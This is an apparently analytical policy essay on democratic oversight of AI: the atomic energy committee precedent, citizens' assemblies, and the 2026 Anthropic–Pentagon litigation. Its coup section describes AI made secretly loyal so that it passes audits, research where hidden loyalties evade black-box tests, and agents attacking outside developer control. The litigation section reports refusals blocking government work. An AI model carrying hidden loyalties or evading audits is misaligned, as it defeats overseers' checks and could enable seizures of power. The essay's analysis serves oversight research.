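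The committee's members also wanted nuclear energy to succeed. Green and Rosenthal saw this "positive sense of mission" as the essence of the committee, and it explains much of the members' unity. The sense of mission became a liability after the 1954 Act opened nuclear power to private companies, because the commission then had to both promote the industry and license its reactors, and the committee overseeing it cared mostly about promotion. Symington was shocked by how closely members and staff worked with the Pentagon, and especially by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear propulsion programme.

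By the early 1970s, much of Congress, including some of the committee's own members, worried about reactor safety. In 1974 President Ford signed a law that replaced the commission with two agencies, one for regulation and one for research and development. The House gave another committee some oversight of civilian nuclear energy. In 1976 Common Cause, an advocacy group, published a study that called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress voted to abolish the committee in August 1977. The law, approved on 20 September, reassigned the committee's functions and added a section on providing information to other committees (U.S. Congress, 1977).

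Common Cause was campaigning, so its language calls for some caution. But Green and Rosenthal had reached much the same factual conclusion fifteen years earlier, and they meant it as praise. They thought ordinary committees would almost certainly have spent substantially less on atomic energy. Admirers and critics agreed that the committee drove the industry forward, but disagreed about whether an overseer should do that.

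In 2004 the 9/11 Commission suggested a joint intelligence committee on the same model, but Congress did not create one. The existing House and Senate intelligence committees had been entitled to be "fully and currently informed" since the 1970s, yet the Commission called their oversight dysfunctional. Copying the phrase into an AI statute would therefore achieve little unless the committee also had staff who knew what to ask for and some way to punish a refusal.

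### The argument from AI-enabled coups

Nuclear secrecy was meant to keep weapons from foreign enemies, but part of the case for legislative oversight of AI concerns threats at home. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy.

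Anyone who wants to take or keep power by force has so far needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and a plot can collapse if enough of them refuse. Davidson and his co-authors expect that AI more capable than people could eventually do their work, so a leader who controlled it would need to persuade almost no one. They add that the head of an AI project could make a system secretly loyal, so that it would pass its tests and work normally until it was time to act for its makers. A small group could also keep the strongest systems to itself and gain an unmatched advantage in planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

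To reduce these dangers, the paper recommends that developers write rules against assisting a coup into their models' specifications and government contracts, audit models for hidden loyalties, and protect them from tampering by insiders. Developers should also disclose what their systems can do and let several independent groups use the most capable ones. Governments should make these measures compulsory and build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. They should buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person should direct enough of it to stage a coup. The paper also advises against one centralised national AI project, unless other risks make it necessary.

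The claim about cooperation has the most support. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) similarly argues that security forces can refuse particular orders, and can overthrow a government that antagonises them too much or let others do so. Research on coups complicates this a little. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who treats a coup as a coordination problem in which units comply partly because they expect others to. A plotter who seems likely to win may therefore need few committed supporters. Human reluctance has been an unreliable barrier, but plotters cannot predict it, and that must deter some of them.

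The evidence so far is mixed on whether AI will be able to replace those people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so without orders from anyone, so AI can already supply organised labour for at least one kind of aggression. But those agents were out of their developer's control, and a plotter would need systems that reliably followed orders. Armies also still depend on people for most physical work. Research that made AI more obedient would reduce the danger of accidents but also remove one of the obstacles to a coup.

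In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built small research models with a hidden loyalty to one politician, whom the models favoured under narrow conditions. Audits that relied on the models' outward behaviour could miss this loyalty. This is far from a military system turning on a government, but it weakens any assurance based only on such tests. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how the problem might begin with a company executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their next system. Today such a group would have to hide its work from many colleagues, but fewer people will be in a position to notice as models take over more of the company's work.

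These remedies also have weaknesses. Buying from several suppliers resembles dividing armed force between rival units, an old safeguard against coups. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* accepts the comparison only if no single coalition could disable every route to recovery. Two suppliers would give little protection if both ran on the same data centres or took updates from the same office. Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that a determined leader could also cancel many of the safeguards on the way to power. A congressional committee has an advantage here because the president neither appoints its members nor pays its staff. It would give people outside the chain of command early knowledge of what a company or agency had built, though it could not physically stop a coup.

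### The 2026 dispute

Several Democratic senators wanted a new committee well before the November elections. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called in September for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy, as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked the leaders of both parties to create one at the start of the next Congress, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*.

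The elections gave the idea practical importance, because Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland was challenging Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, for the post of majority leader. On 19 November John Hickenlooper of Colorado sent both men a letter asking for a plan they could start on their first day (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He suggested a select committee on AI with the "power and resources" to help the Senate keep up with the technology, and said it could complement the existing committees. He also wrote that it would position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI. This partisan argument is awkward because the committee would need Republican cooperation to obtain secrets from a Republican administration.

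Van Hollen answered four days later with a promise to move bipartisan AI bills through the Senate, set up a bipartisan joint committee, and empower existing committees to oversee the industry (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). A joint committee is harder to create than a select committee, which the Senate can set up by itself within days through a resolution. A joint committee also needs the House's approval, and to have legal rights to information, it needs a statute that the president signs or Congress passes over a veto. The Congressional Research Service notes a view that the Atomic Energy Commission might have ignored its duty to inform Congress if the duty had rested only on a resolution.

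*Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how to establish guardrails quickly. Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, objected to the proposed committee. Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, and Wyden has sat on the Intelligence Committee for more than two decades. A similar dispute arose in 1945, when Truman's allies in the House rejected a joint committee because they wanted atomic energy to stay with the standing committees they controlled.

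Then, as now, there were reasons to hesitate besides rivalry over territory. Existing committees already have staff, subpoena powers and authority over particular agencies, and a new one could spend its first year arguing about jurisdiction. But the Commerce Committee deals with the companies, Armed Services with the Pentagon and Intelligence with the spy agencies. The companies, the Pentagon and the spy agencies may all use the same model, and no committee is responsible for following it from the developer into military use. A select committee that shared members with the others could do that without taking bills away from them.

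On 6 December, Slotkin proposed a bipartisan committee from both chambers and called for an immediate pause in developing the most advanced models. In the House, two Democrats and a Republican are starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). A caucus is a voluntary group of members and cannot compel anyone to testify. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican representative, doubts that any of this will work. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote, citing technology companies' funding of political campaigns and their role in writing their own rules.

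### What would carry over to private firms

The atomic committee oversaw a government agency that ran the programme, held the secrets and depended on Congress for money. Frontier developers are private companies that raise their own capital, and they know far more about their systems than any agency does. If the Commerce Department had a duty to keep a committee "fully and currently informed", it could pass on only what it had learned itself. An AI statute would have to place the duty on developers as well, and cover models they use internally or are still training.

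Companies would be easier to question than Strauss was in one respect, because they cannot claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep certain advice from Congress. A committee with subpoena power can demand their documents, including those that contain trade secrets. But enforcing a subpoena in court can take months or years, so the statute should set its own penalties for concealment.

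The committee's other sources of pressure would work poorly for AI. Congress cannot threaten a developer's annual budget, although it can set conditions on military contracts. Senate confirmation of a new regulator, as in the revised FRONTIER Act, would preserve some leverage. Congress lost the legislative veto in 1983, when the Supreme Court ruled that it cannot overturn executive decisions without passing a law. A statute can still require officials to notify the committee and wait before acting, but after that the committee could only try to persuade them. A regulator or a court would need to hold the power to stop a model.

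The atomic committee's expert staff is the feature most worth copying, but an AI committee should employ its experts itself. The atomic committee regularly borrowed staff from the agency it oversaw, which weakened the separation between the two. Borrowing staff from AI companies would be worse, because a handful of firms would then be advising Congress on how to supervise them.

Above all, an AI committee should not copy the atomic committee's monopoly on information and bills. In the 1950s few members of Congress knew or cared much about reactors, so they deferred to the committee. AI affects employment, schools, policing and war, so members will not leave all of it to 18 colleagues, and they should not, given what happened when only the atomic committee could see the evidence. Other committees need a right to see classified findings that bear on their work, and the public needs regular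 reports with as little removed as possible. Committee members should serve limited terms, and the committee should have no mandate to help the industry grow. These rules would not remove the influence of campaign money, but they would make it harder for committee members and companies to maintain a long alliance.

Divided party control of Congress could cause problems that the atomic committee never faced. The same party held both the House and the Senate throughout the committee's thirty years, so nobody knows how such a body would behave if different parties controlled the two chambers. If the rules let minority members request documents and hire some of the staff, questioning would continue whichever party held the chair.

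A notice requirement like the 30-day rule on sharing atomic data could also apply when a government agrees to show military AI records to an international monitor. The committee could then see the terms first and ask why foreign inspectors were getting anything that Congress was not.

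## Public input and citizens' assemblies on AI

A citizens' assembly asks ordinary people to study a problem. Organisers choose the members by lot, brief them, give them time to debate, and ask for recommendations that a government has promised to answer. The process is usually much more open than that of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which shared nuclear secrets with 18 legislators while everyone else had to trust them. AI companies have tried simpler versions of these assemblies to decide how chatbots should behave, and some campaigners want assemblies to set rules for the whole industry.

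### How an assembly works

France held one of the largest assemblies so far, the Citizens' Convention for Climate, in 2019 and 2020. President Emmanuel Macron announced it after the Yellow Vest protests, which began partly over a planned rise in the carbon tax. The members had to propose socially fair ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030.

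Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*, describe how the organisers of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate generated 300,000 phone numbers, reached 11,400 people and picked 190 of those willing to take part, using quotas for age, gender, education, occupation and region. Of these, 159 officially took part, receiving €84 a day plus help with childcare and lost income. Selection by lot brings in people who would never stand for office, but anyone can decline, and the members were more concerned about the environment than the French public.

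Climate scientists briefed the members at the first of seven three-day sessions. The members then split into five groups, on subjects such as housing and transport, and alternated between questioning experts and discussing proposals with facilitators. Between sessions, technical advisers assessed the proposals and lawyers redrafted them as legal text. An organising committee influenced the discussions by choosing the five subjects, but the members were independent enough to drop the carbon tax from the agenda. The process took nine months and cost €6.7 million, and the members approved 149 of 150 measures, rejecting only a cut in the working week from 35 hours to 28.

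Macron had promised to send the proposals "without filter" to a referendum, parliament or the government. A week after the final session he rejected three, and the government then reworked many others into a bill. Members met again in February 2021, before parliament had voted on the bill, and gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 members gave zero on almost everything, apparently in protest.

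The French climate convention's record looks better over a longer period. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, found that France had implemented 20 per cent of the recommendations and another 51 per cent in modified form. The government preferred incentives to regulation, and detailed proposals did better than vague ones. The duty to respond rested on President Macron's promise, and he decided what keeping it meant. Giraudet and colleagues want governments to commit in advance to a clear procedure for following up on an assembly's recommendations.

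### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to help write a constitution, or list of principles, for a chatbot's behaviour. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample of 1,002 adults that roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography. The organisers screened out people who had not read about or discussed generative AI, because participants in earlier trials had submitted confused statements.

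The participants used the website Polis and never met. Polis users vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before writing one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered irrelevant, leaving 275 statements. One of the removed statements was that AI should report illegal activity, which the model could not do at the time but an AI agent with access to email could do today.

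Software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the other. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.72. A statement supported by everyone in one group but only half of the other would score 0.5, so a large group could not simply outvote a small one. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 because that produced 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. Statements that put the common good above individual rights failed, as did those that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

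The researchers reworded the surviving statements as principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, a grader model compared two answers to a prompt and picked the one that better fitted a principle, and the chatbot learned from those choices which answers to prefer. Anthropic trained two small models the same way, one on the public constitution and one on its own.

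The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well at language and mathematics. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

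These results are encouraging, but no test measured how faithfully either model followed its constitution. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* also says that using the same prompts for both models was probably a mistake, since some of the public's principles may not have been very relevant to those prompts.

Anthropic has hardly used the process for later models. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that one clause from the public constitution went into training a model that Anthropic released. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a handful of outside experts, but none from the public. The company can evidently consult people on a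 large scale. Landemore notes that in 2025 it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users about their uses of AI and hopes for it.

### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale, inspired by the one for self-driving cars, that measures how much power a company or government has handed to a democratic process. They illustrate it with rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people:

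- At Level 0, the company writes the rules alone.
- At Level 1, the company asks the public for recommendations when it chooses, on a question it sets, and interprets the answers as it likes.
- At Level 2, a public process produces finished rules that take effect by default. The company can change or veto them only by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand.
- At Level 3, the rules are binding, with an exception only if a procedure agreed in advance finds them infeasible.
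- At Level 4, the company also commits to holding a binding process whenever a certain condition arises, such as the planned deployment of a new model. It can no longer avoid the public by not asking.
- At Level 5, democratic bodies with checks on one another decide when and how these processes take place.

A higher level is better only if the process is good, because binding a company to the verdict of an uninformed or unrepresentative group could do harm. The framework therefore assesses representation, deliberation, resistance to manipulation and other qualities separately. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, makes binding decisions on individual posts, which puts it at Level 4, but Meta did not design it to represent the public.

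Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at Level 1, with some hesitation. It could have reached Level 2 if Anthropic had set criteria beforehand for editing and accepting the results, and Level 3 if the company had also promised to adopt the results.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme is at most Level 1 by the same definitions. In May 2023 the company offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide how AI should behave. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) says that the experiments were not intended to be binding and that the answers mattered less than finding better methods of reaching them. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, and some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. One team's American participants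 produced guidelines, including on vaccine information, that each won more than 72 per cent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

A successor project, which is a clear case of Level 1, did affect OpenAI's rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible replies to difficult prompts, and an AI model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models. The people and the model agreed about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that, after an internal review, the company adopted some changes based on the disagreements, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI didn't check the final wording with the participants.

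### Can the public's decision bind a company?

Critics of these exercises object that the company gains a democratic reputation while giving up little, since it still makes the decisions. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's 2023 programme, complains that it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. Participants could influence how a chatbot answers questions, but nobody asked them whether a company should train a more powerful model or sell it to an army. They also had no right to question an executive or demand reasons when the company rejected their advice.

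Ovadya and colleagues reply that a weak mandate can be the first step towards a binding one. They argue that companies and the public need practice, and that a failed attempt to transfer too much power at once could discredit the idea. They answer the objection that governments should simply regulate by saying that companies can act faster, know more about their systems and operate across borders. They also think that sharing some decisions would harm a company less than losing public trust or facing an antitrust case.

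Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have collected public input but kept the power to reject it. In a commercial emergency, a company might break a voluntary promise to give up that power, and even Macron's public promise did not protect every proposal from France's citizens' assembly. A law or contract would be harder to abandon, and could name a regulator or court to enforce it.

But binding mandates raise a different problem, because voters can neither elect nor remove an assembly's members. Giraudet and colleagues cite critics who call assemblies "democratic shortcuts" around the wider public. The French members voted against holding a referendum on most of the measures that legally qualified for one, and they won little support outside the assembly. Ireland handled this better by following its assemblies with three referendums, two of which produced the outcome the members had recommended.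 For AI, Level 2 is probably the right target for now, provided that an elected legislature holds the veto and must publish its reasons.

### A constitution council and a global assembly

Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026). The council would consist of 100 Americans chosen by lot for two-year terms. After three months of briefings, they would select three constitutions from drafts by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. CAISI would assess the drafts and could recall the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. Companies could choose not to adopt any of the three, but they would then give up federal contracts that required one.

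This would give the public a real decision without a new licensing regime. It would probably have most influence on companies that depend on government sales, and Frazier expects other large customers to prefer the same standard. But the council would select constitutions rather than write them, and government and industry experts would compile its training materials. If companies submitted most of the serious drafts, members might have to choose among three that all reflected what the industry already wanted. Someone would also have to check whether a model followed its chosen constitution, which Huang and colleagues could not measure directly.

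In *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, One Project, a group that campaigns for economic democracy, proposes a Global AI Assembly modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Citizens' assemblies would decide which risks are unacceptable and how to share the wealth from AI, and a technical body would turn their decisions into enforceable standards. The institution would also hold shares in AI companies on the public's behalf. Local assemblies would handle matters such as whether a town accepts a data centre.

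One Project relies mostly on governments for enforcement. They could restrict advanced chips, regulate companies, tax automation or attach conditions to bailouts, and One Project argues that the democracies controlling the chip supply could begin without China. Those governments would have to accept orders from an assembly that could not compel them, and One Project doesn't explain why they would. It is also too confident about the precedents. It calls the French climate recommendations "binding", although Macron vetoed three, and claims that an assembly can produce policy in weeks, although the French convention took nine months, including delays from a strike and the pandemic.

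According to DeSmog's *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80* (2026), a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly of 105 people first met on 17 January and plans to discuss AI later in the year. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) reports that researchers and campaigners called in July for a citizens' track in the UN's talks on AI governance. Landemore wants the UN to convene a global assembly on AI after national ones. She expects its conclusions to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments damage their reputations by flouting.

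### Lay members and military secrets

One Project would keep its assembly out of individual classified operations, just as Congress does not approve individual missions. The assembly would set a framework, and the technical body would apply it. This avoids delaying urgent decisions, but it leaves open how assembly members would learn whether an army had followed the framework.

Randomly chosen people sometimes see secrets. Jurors in American federal trials don't need security clearances, even when the evidence is classified, although a 1980 law lets the government ask the judge to allow summaries in place of sensitive documents. But a jury hears one case, while a citizens' assembly overseeing military AI would need to follow programmes for years. If officials vetted its members for foreign contacts, debts and drug use, the assembly would no longer represent the population, and the executive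 would influence who sat on it. Without vetting, each new intake would add a hundred unscreened people who knew the secrets.

Some courts that hear secret evidence use security-cleared lawyers instead. Under a 1997 British law, a special advocate can represent someone who is fighting deportation on national security grounds. The advocate sees the secret evidence and challenges it in a closed hearing, but after seeing it generally needs permission to discuss the case with the person. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights found that an advocate cannot usefully challenge the evidence if the person knows too little about the allegations to give instructions. The American court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance can also appoint cleared outsiders to argue before it, usually on new or significant legal questions, but its judges can decide a case does not need them.

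A security-cleared advocate has the expertise and continuity that a lay assembly lacks, and argues before a judge who can act on the argument. An assembly could supply the public mandate. For example, it might recommend requiring a person to review the evidence before every strike that AI proposes. If the legislature adopted that rule, advocates could inspect the records and argue in court about whether units had followed it. The assembly could recommend the rule without seeing any secrets, since the rule would be public. The advocates could then report how many breaches the court had found, but the assembly's members would have to take the details on trust.

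## Limits on American military AI: the Anthropic dispute and the rules before Congress

Congress could require a person to review the evidence before every strike that AI proposes, but it had not done so when 2026 began. The limits on American forces' use of AI came mostly from a Defense Department directive, which the department could rewrite on its own, and from clauses in its contracts with AI companies. Two of those clauses started a dispute between Anthropic and the department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Judges have since ruled on whether the government could shut the company out for insisting on them. In the defence bill for 2027, senators took up the separate question of what the military may do with AI.

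### A contract with two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Much of what the public knows about the terms of that use comes from litigation, especially the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. By January 2026 Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

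Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, recorded a risk score for each prompt, but the company had no access to the scores. Anthropic would have learned that a unit had broken the terms only if somebody told it.

The Pentagon accepted these restrictions for about two years. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

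Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law never addressed. For example, American agencies can already buy commercial records of people's movements without a warrant, and a capable model could turn millions of those records into individual profiles.

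Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the department's position on 9 January, when he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI. The American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January made the disagreement worse. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company raised concerns with Palantir, a military software contractor, about its technology's role in the operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to the use.

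On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, the department would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem contradictory, since the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential. Hegseth also pointed out that he had other vendors, and OpenAI soon announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

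Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael was still sending Amodei contract language, with a note that "we are very close here".

### Two statutes and two rulings

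Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a separate court. Section 3252 of the military code, which dates from 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its use. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a decision under the 2018 act, so Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington on 9 March.

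The early court rulings differed. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's measures while the case went on. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records the court's reasoning that judges should not manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during an active conflict.

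Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favour. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael warned of back doors and of Anthropic disabling Claude in the middle of a battle. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from the claim about back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that this distrust came from the company's public criticism, and that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for speech. She cited Hegseth's post accusing Anthropic of "arrogance", and noted that no one had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press.

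Lin also held that the government should have let Anthropic respond before acting, that the company did not meet the definition in section 3252, and that no law allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with it. She rejected the company's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers. She stressed that the Pentagon could buy its AI from whomever it liked.

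On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. He reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that those restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. In 2025, for example, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority thought Anthropic's good intentions made no difference, because the 2018 act "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

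Anthropic answered that it had no kill switch. The majority replied that the Pentagon would always need newer models, and that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each new version through training. The judges also did not expect Hegseth to examine every contractor's use of Claude before breaking with the company completely. They held that Anthropic had received a fair hearing after the designation, and that Hegseth had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

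Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts, which do not include a contractor openly enforcing a limit in its contract. She added that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, since "any person" is plainly broader than "an adversary" and the majority did not dispute Lin's reading of section 3252, but they conflict on motive. Amodei refused the terms and publicly criticised them on the same day, so the timing does little to show which the government was reacting to. Lin also had a government filing in which the government worried that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract permitted. She took this as a concession that accepting the terms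 would not have saved the company, which is hard to reconcile with the majority's view that the refusal was the reason for the government's action.

The majority also reads the 2018 act very broadly. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so any of them could count as a supply-chain risk under this reading. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas put aside the political rhetoric and the supposed kill switch and said the Pentagon was still left with an unpredictable model. That worry is fair, but it applies equally to Anthropic's competitors. The remaining check is that the secretary must find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, and the majority applied it lightly.

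On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians have backed the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, and the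 Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 act remained in force.

### Should a supplier set limits?

Voters choose the president and Congress controls the money, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If a supplier's terms determine which lawful operations a commander may carry out, the supplier is making military policy without being accountable to anyone for the results. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their limits if the Pentagon called for authorisation in real time, but an officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company's approval. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses after the military has come to depend on it.

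Anthropic's reply relies on the same freedom to decline. Companies often refuse to sell for lawful purposes. In 2016, for example, Pfizer stopped distributors from supplying its drugs for executions. Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He also had information the department needed, since a developer knows better than most customers where its model fails. And a promise to stay within "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does. A supplier's refusal is one of the few obstacles left if a government itself wants to misuse AI, which is the danger raised in the argument about AI-enabled coups.

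These positions are less opposed than they appear. If the Pentagon had only stopped buying Claude, it would have kept full control of its operations and Anthropic would have kept its limits. The more drastic measures, such as the ban on contractors' unrelated business, do nothing to strengthen civilian control of the military and mostly discourage other suppliers from saying no to the Pentagon.

But Anthropic's limits were a poor substitute for public rules. The company could not tell whether the Pentagon was respecting them, it could have changed them at any time, and another supplier could impose none. The two limits also call for different decision-makers. Independent military testers could examine whether Claude is reliable enough to pick targets, since that is largely a technical matter. However good the software gets, legislators should decide how much the government is allowed to know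 about its own citizens.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon already has a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target, although many people assume that such approval is required.

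American officials have told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that the word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon and the situation. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles fires too quickly for anyone to approve each shot, but the captain exercises judgment when switching it on, knowing roughly what will come within range. By contrast, someone who launches a drone to search a town for hours may know little about the people it will find. The department could call the human judgment "appropriate" in both cases. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition.

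The directive has more force through its review procedure. Senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. They check whether the weapon has passed realistic tests, whether operators can understand and control it, and whether it complies with the law of war. Some defensive systems, like the ship's gun, are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

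All of these officials belong to the department that wants the weapon. In 2023 Congress required the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, and in 2024 Congress added a requirement for periodic reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. The directive also leaves out most of the software around weapons. A model that helps officers plan a raid, as Claude may have done in Venezuela, does not select and attack targets, so the senior review would not cover it.

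### The Senate committee's June text

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. The Republican majority accepted language that largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Arms Control Association says the framework largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

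The draft would turn the directive's review into law, so a future secretary could not abolish it with a memo. It keeps the phrase about appropriate judgment and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. That addition would make it harder for an officer to blame the software. It would also be unfair to an officer who had no real chance to intervene, and several other clauses are meant to guarantee that chance.

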